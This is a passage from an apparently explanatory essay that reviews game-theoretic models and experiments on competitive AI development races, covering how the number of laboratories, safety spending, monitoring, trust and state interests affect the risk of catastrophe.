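Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. With two laboratories, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month, and they put 11 percent of their computing power into research and run a 53 percent risk. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 percent a month, and they put 5 percent of their computing power into safety and the rest into research, which raises the risk to 81 percent.

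These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not increase the total danger when all keep the same pace. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, each may slow down a little as more join, but in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total risk still rises with every addition.

Publishing all capability research immediately would have the same effect as a common rule. Every discovery would reach all the laboratories on the same day, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a laboratory could arrive a month earlier only by bringing all three laboratories forward by a month. At the racing speed, that would add the full 8.3 percent of hazard to save 0.25 percent in waiting, which would leave even a selfish company much worse off.

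In practice, publication is slower and less complete. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best private ones since January 2026. In Gan's model, a four-month head start would still raise a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 40 percent. Published findings would also help foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

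*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supplied several of Gan's figures and makes a narrower proposal. It would require companies to spend perhaps a quarter of their computing power on safety research and to publish nearly all of that work. A company that secretly used that computing power to improve its models would then pay for the research and hand the results to its competitors. The group is more doubtful about the United States publishing all its AI research without an international agreement.

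### Can one laboratory slow the race alone?

If one of the three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. By Gan's formulas, the laboratory that slowed would arrive about four years after the others and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

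The others slow down slightly because each now has an even chance of winning and so has more to lose. If the prize were smaller compared with the laboratories' ordinary business, the others would instead respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

In this model, a voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to keep to the common pace would not last. Once they had all slowed down, another month of waiting would be worth only 0.25 percent, but each laboratory requires 8.3 percent before it chooses to wait. Any of them could gain by breaking the pledge, especially in secret.

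### Would more safety research be enough?

Gan also tests what happens if every laboratory has to spend more on safety, with the extra computing power coming from customers.

| Share for safety research | Share racing laboratories put into capability research | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

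The laboratories offset part of the extra safety by going faster. When they know more about safety, another month of delay removes less danger, so they have less reason to wait. Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive. When it produces 25 percent more knowledge a month, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

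That still leaves most of the benefit. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent would be an enormous achievement by ordinary standards, though the common rule does much better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another companion paper, notes that taking the computing power for extra safety work from capability research also slows progress.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a much more drastic shift towards safety. A laboratory spends the first year of takeoff entirely on safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of that power to keep up the pace, and the rest can stay in safety research. The risk falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. The common rule, with the same 12-month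 delay but only 5 percent for safety, leaves a risk of 47 percent. How laboratories use extra time can therefore matter as much as how much they get. However, this plan leaves customers without service for 30 months, which no company would choose while it has competitors.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from hurrying. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still set its own speed.

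In the model, audits can reduce risk only by increasing safety work or making it more productive. Whether they would do either is uncertain, because the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. Gan's conclusion also depends on the audits having no power over development. An auditor who could stop a training run would be setting a speed limit, and the model does not include auditors with that power.

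### How far can we trust the numbers?

The results depend on the speed Gan assumes, which is a reasonable guess about research spending and may even be low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving customers, so research and training made up about 74 percent of the total. With an assumed share of 75 percent for capability research, the risk when racing rises to 79 percent and the contest's share of the gap hardly changes.

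That stability is less reassuring than it looks, because Gan adjusts the strength of the contest each time to fit the assumed speed. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves an AI company's odds. If Gan keeps the original contest strength and halves the prize's share of their value, the laboratories put only 8 percent into research, and the risk under racing falls to 49 percent.

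The low discount rate is another reason to attribute the speed to the contest. At 0.25 percent a month, impatience adds almost nothing. If laboratories discounted the future at 2.75 percent a month, or about 33 percent a year, the hazard externality would produce the whole racing speed without any contest. Laboratories following a common rule would then choose a research share of 3.1 percent and accept a 33 percent risk. Such a discount rate is very high for a secure company, but perhaps not for one that is losing billions a year and needs a breakthrough before its money runs out.

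The danger figures come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control. Its example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk, which strict risk limits could cut to about 40 percent. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the 40 percent figure by treating the risk limits as a 12-month pause, which is a large assumption. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as Gan estimates, racing laboratories put all they can into capabilities and the risk reaches 89 percent.

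If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest strength makes a 50 percent research share a racing laboratory's best choice. With the original contest strength, the laboratories then go as fast as they can. In a slower, 36-month takeoff, the main results have the same direction as before.

Real laboratories could also change speed along the way, but those in the model choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot race through the early stages and then take a year over the last one. The AI Futures Project criticises fixed shares because most of the extra time they gain comes early, when AI is still fairly safe, and little comes at the end, when time is most valuable. The model also gives laboratories no income from customers during takeoff, so they lose no sales by moving chips into research. Both simplifications could change how fast the laboratories go.

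The model's largest omission is what happens to people outside the three companies, including their deaths and losses and the benefits they would get from having advanced AI sooner. The common rule picks the speed that is best for the companies together, and the hazard externality covers only the harm each company does to the other two. The 6 percent risk is therefore what the companies would choose together for their own sake, and the public might well want a different speed.

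Suppose the three $1,000 billion laboratories from the earlier example are already moving at the common rule's pace. If one of them waits another month, it loses $27.5 billion and removes only a twelfth of a percentage point of hazard. It would still choose to wait if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of $33 trillion, which is $32 trillion more than its own stake. That extra $32 trillion is about 3 percent of the $1,100 trillion that a catastrophe cost the world in the previous example. A laboratory that counted that share of other people's losses would keep to the slow pace voluntarily, even if the contest to be first were just as intense.

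## When does fear of a shared disaster make competitors slow down?

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share at the start and keep it, so none can respond to a rival's restraint by also holding back. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, study two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. They find that the firms' fear of losing their own profits is sometimes enough to make both slow down, without a regulator or any concern for the public.

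Tan argued that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when racers deploy, because it lowers all their payoffs equally and cancels out. The size cancels out only if the danger is the same whether a racer deploys or lets its rival deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, so it has a reason to wait.

### Two firms that watch each other

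Each firm picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race at full speed. Its capability *A* is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The distance by which the more capable system is ahead of safety is *D*, and the hazard of a disaster is

0 if *D* ≤ 0, and *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*) if *D* > 0

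The first term is a jump in danger as soon as capability passes safety, and the second starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows. Until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, firm *i*, whose rival is *j*, earns a profit of

exp(*α* × *A*ᵢ − *β* × *A*ⱼ)

A firm's profit therefore rises with its own progress at the rate *α* and falls with its rival's at the rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

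Suppose *α* is 30 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and the hazard is 10 percent a year whenever capability is ahead of safety. They start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, and each firm is worth 1 / (0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10) = 5 years of its current profit. If both advance only as fast as safety, profits grow half as fast but there is no hazard, so each firm is worth 1 / (0.20 − 0.05) = 6.7 years of its current profit.

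| Value of firm A, in years of current profit | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| A races | 10 | 5 |

If the firms had to choose one speed for good, this would be another prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. But if B is watching, A cannot keep the 10 years of profit, because B would start racing too and A would end up with 5 instead of the 6.7 it had. B's threat is believable because racing is its best response if A races. Both firms can therefore keep pacing for purely selfish reasons.

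### Three levels of danger

Whether restraint lasts depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs.

| Hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, a firm gains by racing even if its rival immediately joins in, so the threat of a race deters neither firm.

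The upper cutoff is the growth that a frontrunner gives up by slowing to a safe pace while its rival races on. The rival's progress will hurt the frontrunner's profits either way, so the frontrunner compares only its own lost growth with the hazard it avoids. If the hazard is larger, the frontrunner prefers to stay at the safe pace until the rival catches up, even if it expects nothing in return. A firm that is level or behind cannot reduce the hazard by slowing alone, because the hazard depends on the more capable system.

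Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects its rival to. This middle range has a width of (1 − *g*) × *β*, so it widens as the firms do more damage to each other's profits. As *β* approaches *α*, the lower cutoff falls towards zero, because two firms that mostly take business from each other gain little by speeding up together. The upper cutoff stays the same. Fiercer competition therefore lets firms agree to pace at lower levels of danger, but makes them no less likely to race if they distrust each other.

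The cutoffs apply directly when the hazard is constant above the safety line. If the hazard grows with distance above the line, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make a race equally harmful.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If safety in the example moved at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent, and at a hazard of 10 percent, pacing would be the only option. Gan's laboratories, by contrast, sped up a little when safety research became more productive. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid all danger by keeping to the pace of safety research, and they give up less growth by doing so when that pace is faster.

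Pacing also requires the frontrunner to give up its lead, which its investors might hate. In the main version, the frontrunner waits while a laggard races to catch up, and only then do they advance together.

Firms also will not always wait for safety to catch up if it is already far behind, because during a pause their existing systems remain dangerous and profits do not grow. In the example, two evenly matched firms with a hazard of 10 percent would pause if safety needed less than about 2.3 years to catch up. If it needed longer, both would race.

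The real danger may be too low to make competitors slow down. In 2023, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over ten years, that is between 1 and 3 percent a year, a level at which competitors in the example race. The example's cutoffs are invented, but faster-growing profits would raise them and make it even harder for competitors to slow down.

Even a little concern for other people would change this. At a hazard of 3 percent a year, each firm in the example is worth 7.7 years of profit if both race and 6.7 if both pace. Pacing becomes the better choice for both if each also counts a catastrophe's harm to other people as a loss of about eight years of its own current profit. For a firm earning $50 billion a year, that is about $400 billion, less than 0.05 percent of the $1,100 trillion that a catastrophe cost the world in the earlier example.

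### When rivals hide their progress

Companies use new models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival can never catch up.

In the example, with a hazard of 10 percent a year, the firms can keep to the safe pace if the delay is less than about four years. With a hazard of 6 percent, the limit is eight months. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research.

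This version optimistically assumes that hidden models create neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them, but a firm could also lose control of a model it uses only internally.

Whether competitors slow down depends on whether they trust each other as well as whether they can see each other's decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can stop developing but can never restart. In their model, the danger comes only from building stronger systems, so once both firms have stopped, they create no new danger and keep earning from the systems they have. When the danger is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does too. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, one can stop first, knowing that its rival will follow.

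If a firm stops and its rival takes too long to find out, the firm may fall far behind in the meantime, so both may keep racing until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. When trust is very low, racing until disaster is the only outcome. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other.

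A modest improvement in monitoring can even make matters worse. Each firm would like to stop second, after its rival has given up the chance to get ahead. When news arrives faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Still faster news solves the problem, because a firm that stops first then loses very little before the other follows.

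### Racing for something with negative value

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down when the danger is high. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms keep racing even when they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

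This produces a critical number of firms, below which AGI is safe enough that the firms expect to gain from achieving it. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, which is much like Shulman's reason.

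A simplified example makes the trap clearer. Let AGI be worth $100 billion to the firm that gets there first and nothing to the others. A catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion, and its probability is *q*. The expected value of getting there first is

(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × 300

which is positive only if *q* is below 25 percent. The critical number of firms is reached when competition pushes the risk past that level.

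Suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI and the risk of disaster is 30 percent. Building it first is then worth −$20 billion on average. A firm that drops out expects to lose $90 billion if a rival builds it. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects to lose $76 billion. Each firm therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if none of them built AGI.

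The trap exists only if the other firms would be almost as dangerous after one firm left. If leaving lowered the risk from 30 to 25 percent, the firm would expect to lose $75 billion, and it would do slightly better by leaving than by staying. Anything that leads rivals to slow down when one firm does therefore weakens the case for racing. Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals then slow down as well.

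The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, they also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Above the critical number, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when many firms are competing and raise it when only a few are.

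The contrast with Fudenberg and Koh comes mainly from timing. The firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* decide once and cannot change course when a rival does. They therefore can't reward or punish their rivals, and each has to take the danger the others create as given.

### Do extra competitors always make the race worse?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that extra competitors can make a race safer. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but also bring it closer to a threshold whose position nobody knows. If any player crosses the threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe.

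The risk of a shared disaster depends only on the least restricted technology. A player that is more careful than its most careless rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so all the players end up with equally loose restrictions. The player that cares most about winning determines how loose they are, because it is the first to gain by loosening them further.

Let *N* be the number of players and *v* the value of victory to the keenest one, if surviving defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. Let *d* measure how decisive an advantage in strength is. When the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the safest outcome the players can sustain has a probability of catastrophe of

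1 / (1 + [*N*² / (*N* − 1)] × [(1 + *v*/*N*) / (*d* × *v*)])

unless removing every restriction would be less dangerous than that. Polborn's example sets *v* to 0.1. Such a player would accept at most a 9 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for turning certain defeat into certain victory. Against a single rival, a player with a technology 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time if *d* is 3, and 95 percent if it is 30.

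| Number of players | Risk when strength matters moderately (*d* = 3) | Risk when it is nearly decisive (*d* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Risk is highest with two players because a small gain in strength is most likely to change who wins when there is only one rival. Adding rivals makes that gain less likely to be enough, but it does not reduce the harm to a player that triggers a catastrophe, since that player dies however many others die with it. In Gan's main model, by contrast, each extra laboratory reduces the share of the danger that each of the others creates, so each has less reason to be careful.

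Players who would accept only a 9 percent risk for certain victory end up running a 42 percent risk for an even chance of it. These are the best outcomes, and there is always a worse one in which everyone abandons all restrictions, because nobody can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

A new competitor makes the race safer only if it is not much keener to win than those already in it. With five players and *d* at 3, the risk rises from 4.5 to 18 percent for everybody if one player values victory at 0.5 instead of 0.1.

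Polborn's two models give different results about numbers because they describe different contests. In the 2025 model, every player has a product to compete with, restrictions take no resources, and the danger comes from the least restricted product. In the 2026 model, firms race to reach AGI first, and they can't use the same chips and engineers for both safety and speed. The later model seems closer to the race between AI companies, which face the same trade-off. The earlier one is more relevant to decisions such as how much freedom to give a finished system.

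### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competitors may also slow down to let a rival take the first risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can each launch an AI product at once or test it first. Testing gives an imperfect sign of whether the product is safe. Launching early reveals to everyone whether it is safe and also wins a larger share of the market. Because AI companies build their products with similar methods, one firm's experience helps the other judge whether its own product is safe.

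Suppose two firms have the same technology, which has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and testing can't show whether it is. An unsafe launch costs the firm that makes it $40 million. If the product is safe, the first firm to launch earns $15 million alone in the first year, and each firm earns $10 million in the second. Going first is worth 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 40 = $5.5 million. Waiting while the other firm goes first is worth 0.7 × 10 = $7 million, because the second firm launches only after it knows the product is safe. Each firm therefore prefers the other to go first, and if both wait, neither ever launches.

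If the first firm instead keeps more of its customers, so that it earns $14 million in the second year and the other earns $6 million, going first is worth $8.3 million and waiting only $4.2 million, so a moderate change in the first firm's advantage turns a waiting game into a race.

More danger makes the firms slower to launch. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms launch too early when the chance of an unsafe product is low. When it is higher, they wait too long for each other, and when it is very high, they both hold back, as they would if they decided together. "Too early" and "too long" are judged here by the firms' combined profits. Since each firm pays for only part of the harm it causes, society could still prefer a delay where the firms would agree to launch.

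Firms with similar technology are more likely to race to launch prematurely, even though each can learn more from the other's experience. If one firm's product turns out to be safe, the other's probably will too, so each firm expects a viable competitor and has more reason to launch first. Choi and colleagues also describe a race driven by fear of missing out, in which each firm launches because it expects the other to, though both would wait if they expected each other to wait.

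Waiting works in this model because a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That assumption is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But a company cannot learn from a rival's mistake if the mistake destroys them both, so this reason for restraint is weakest for the worst catastrophes.

The four models make different assumptions about whether competitors can respond to each other and what restraint would achieve.

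| Model | What each competitor chooses | Can it respond to rivals? | What makes it hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its speed at every moment | Yes, as soon as it sees a change | High danger, and a rival that would notice cheating |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | One division of resources between speed and safety | No | Few rivals with equal resources, or binding commitments |
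| Polborn | One level of restrictions | No | A keenest rival that is not too eager to win |
| Choi and colleagues | An early launch or a later one | Yes, after a rival's launch | The chance to learn from the rival's experience |

AI companies release models every few months and can change their plans in between, so it is too pessimistic to assume that each company chooses only once. But they see only part of what their rivals do, so they are unlikely to respond instantly. Their situation is probably closest to Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress, where restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

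### How people behave in an experimental AI race

These models assume that competitors calculate correctly, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who competed in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival did not. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they tied.

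Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything but their rival's earnings were unaffected. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who had chosen unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk, and a player who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people who disliked risk in a separate test to play more safely. But unsafe choices were about equally common at both risk levels, and attitudes to risk did not predict them. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

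The payoffs help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. A player needs to be only slightly ahead to win the whole prize. Suppose two players would otherwise choose safe development for nine rounds, tie, and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the prize and has 110.4 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10 percent risk of losing those points, so the player would still average about 99 points.

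When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was not associated with greater caution.

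The rules also gave players who had fallen behind a reason other than fear to develop unsafely. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so one with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk. In a real race, a catastrophe could harm the losers too.

These patterns came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a registered test to turn up chance results, and they do not establish what caused the choices. A player's moves also depend on the whole history of play, not just the last round. All the groups faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. Because nobody's setback harmed anyone else, it also does not test the hazard externality. It does suggest that many people match a rival's unsafe conduct, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when they race in response to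 a rival's racing.

### Experiments with a shared loss

An older series of experiments tests how people respond to a shared danger without a race. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, everyone risked losing it.

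| Risk of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached the target | Average kept per person if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 out of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 out of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | None out of 10 | €36 |

Members of successful groups kept an average of €20 each, so at a 10 percent risk the students were better off paying nothing. At 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as paying nothing, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. Fear of a shared loss made people more cooperative, but it did not make cooperation reliable, even when the risk was very high and everyone knew how to avoid it.

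Cooperation in these games depends heavily on whether players know how much is needed to prevent the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a similar game with groups of ten. When players knew the amount needed to prevent a catastrophe, most groups paid it. When they knew only that the amount was somewhere within a range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be reduced cooperation much less.

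AI developers do not know where their threshold is either, and unlike the students, they also compete for a prize. Milinski's game at the 90 percent risk level could be changed to include a prize for the player who keeps the most money, with ties broken by drawing lots. A player could then face a situation where all six have paid equally and that player's last €2 will decide whether the group reaches its target.

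That player should pay, however large the prize. Paying gives a one-in-six chance of the prize, while withholding the money puts the player first but leaves only a 10 percent chance of keeping anything. If nobody knows the target and the last €2 lowers the risk of failure by only 2 percentage points, withholding it is better, and a larger prize increases the temptation.

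## Is the calculation different for states?

A state that loses the AI race could be coerced by a rival state, whereas a company may go bankrupt. A rival with far better AI might find the state's missile submarines and intercept its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate, which would let the rival threaten it freely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this fear and the political scientist James Fearon's reply that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Losing the race would also reduce the state's income. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect the first country to reach AGI to gain markets and influence over technical standards along with military power.

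A large state would also bear a much larger share of the harm from a catastrophe than any company would. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and produces about a quarter of its output, while China has about 17 percent of the people and produces about a sixth of the output. A company with 5,000 employees employs less than a millionth of the world's people. If a catastrophe hit every country equally, the two leading states would together suffer about a fifth of the deaths and two fifths of the lost output, so most of the harm would still fall on other countries.

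### Do a state's own losses justify more safety?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

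The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Multiplying 0.1 percent by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans gives about 180,000 lives saved on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

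The 0.1 percentage point figure is the weak point because it is their judgement, not a measurement. AI safety research and governance also make up at most $10 billion of the package, so the result does not show that the United States should slow AI down.

By the same method, the US government would count the deaths of 5/9 of all Americans as a loss of about $1,300 trillion. The two firms in the earlier example would have refused their shortcut if they had counted just $4 trillion of other people's losses. A government that cared only about its own citizens, and wanted only money from AI, would therefore insist on much more caution than its companies would choose.

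A state that considers only its own interests would still do too little for the world. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points but costs $1 trillion. On their cautious figures, the United States should not fund it alone, but it would be worth the money for a group of countries that shared the cost. A country of 5 million people that valued lives in the same way would pay at most about $10 billion.

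This test also assumes that safety costs only money. A government that thinks caution could leave it at a rival's mercy has to weigh much more than money against the lives at risk.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two selfish states would stop racing to superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

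In the model, each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and it covers disasters short of extinction as well as extinction itself.

Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0, the state doesn't mind who wins, and if *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. Losing control is worth −*C* to both states, whoever caused it. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, the gap between defeat and losing control is twice the gap between victory and defeat.

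The other two quantities determine each state's odds of winning. The capability gap *Δ* is the frontrunner's lead, and racing helps a state as much as an extra lead of 0.15 would. The larger the uncertainty *σ*, the less a lead matters. If both states race or neither does, the frontrunner's odds of winning are exp(*Δ*/*σ*) to 1.

Take two evenly matched states, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races instead, its odds rise from 1 to 1 to exp(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5 to 1, so it wins 82 percent of the time. Racing is then worth

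0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

or about 0.69 − 0.12*C*. This equals 0.5 when *C* is 1.59. If *C* is higher, a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too. For any lead and any winner's advantage, the general formula in the appendix is

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)] × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

where *s* is the chance that a racing state's system is safe, here 0.85.

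A state that expects its rival to race needs a far stronger reason to pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race and still 12 percent if only the rival does, because the rival will probably win. Pausing therefore lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, and it cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. The state pauses only if *C* is above 8.9.

The two thresholds change when one state is ahead. In the table, the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, which would give it an 88 percent chance of winning if both states paused.

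| Cost of losing control, *C* | Two evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When *C* is 2 and one state is well ahead, the frontrunner can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The laggard would have only a 12 percent chance of winning if it paused too. Racing raises that to 38 percent, which is enough for the laggard to accept the danger.

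Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If *W* is 0.5, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.59 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.9. More uncertainty also helps, because a shortcut is then less likely to decide the race. With *σ* at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds superintelligence.

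The model makes pausing look easier than it would be. A real moratorium would delay or give up the benefits of superintelligence, but the states in the model get them immediately and without risk. If a state that paused and won still had a 5 percent chance of losing control, the first threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 2.7.

*C* also includes only each state's own losses. Suppose the United States puts its *C* at 1 and therefore races. There are about 24 foreigners for every American, so if the United States counted each foreign life as a tenth of an American one, its *C* would rise to 3.4, and it would be willing to pause if China did. China has a larger share of the world's people, so the same change would raise its *C* from 1 to only about 1.5, which is not quite enough to make it willing to pause. These calculations assume that people in other countries do not care who wins.

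Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see the danger as more serious. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries the same year, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This evidence shows that governments have heard the warnings, but it doesn't show that they consider catastrophe much worse than defeat. In September 2026 President Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

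### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who defend the race say that if they don't build AGI, someone worse will, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this argument. By that reasoning, states face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two firms that cut safety, but whether they do depends on the payoffs.

Abraham and colleagues put the condition in its simplest form. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to normal speed while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

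(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

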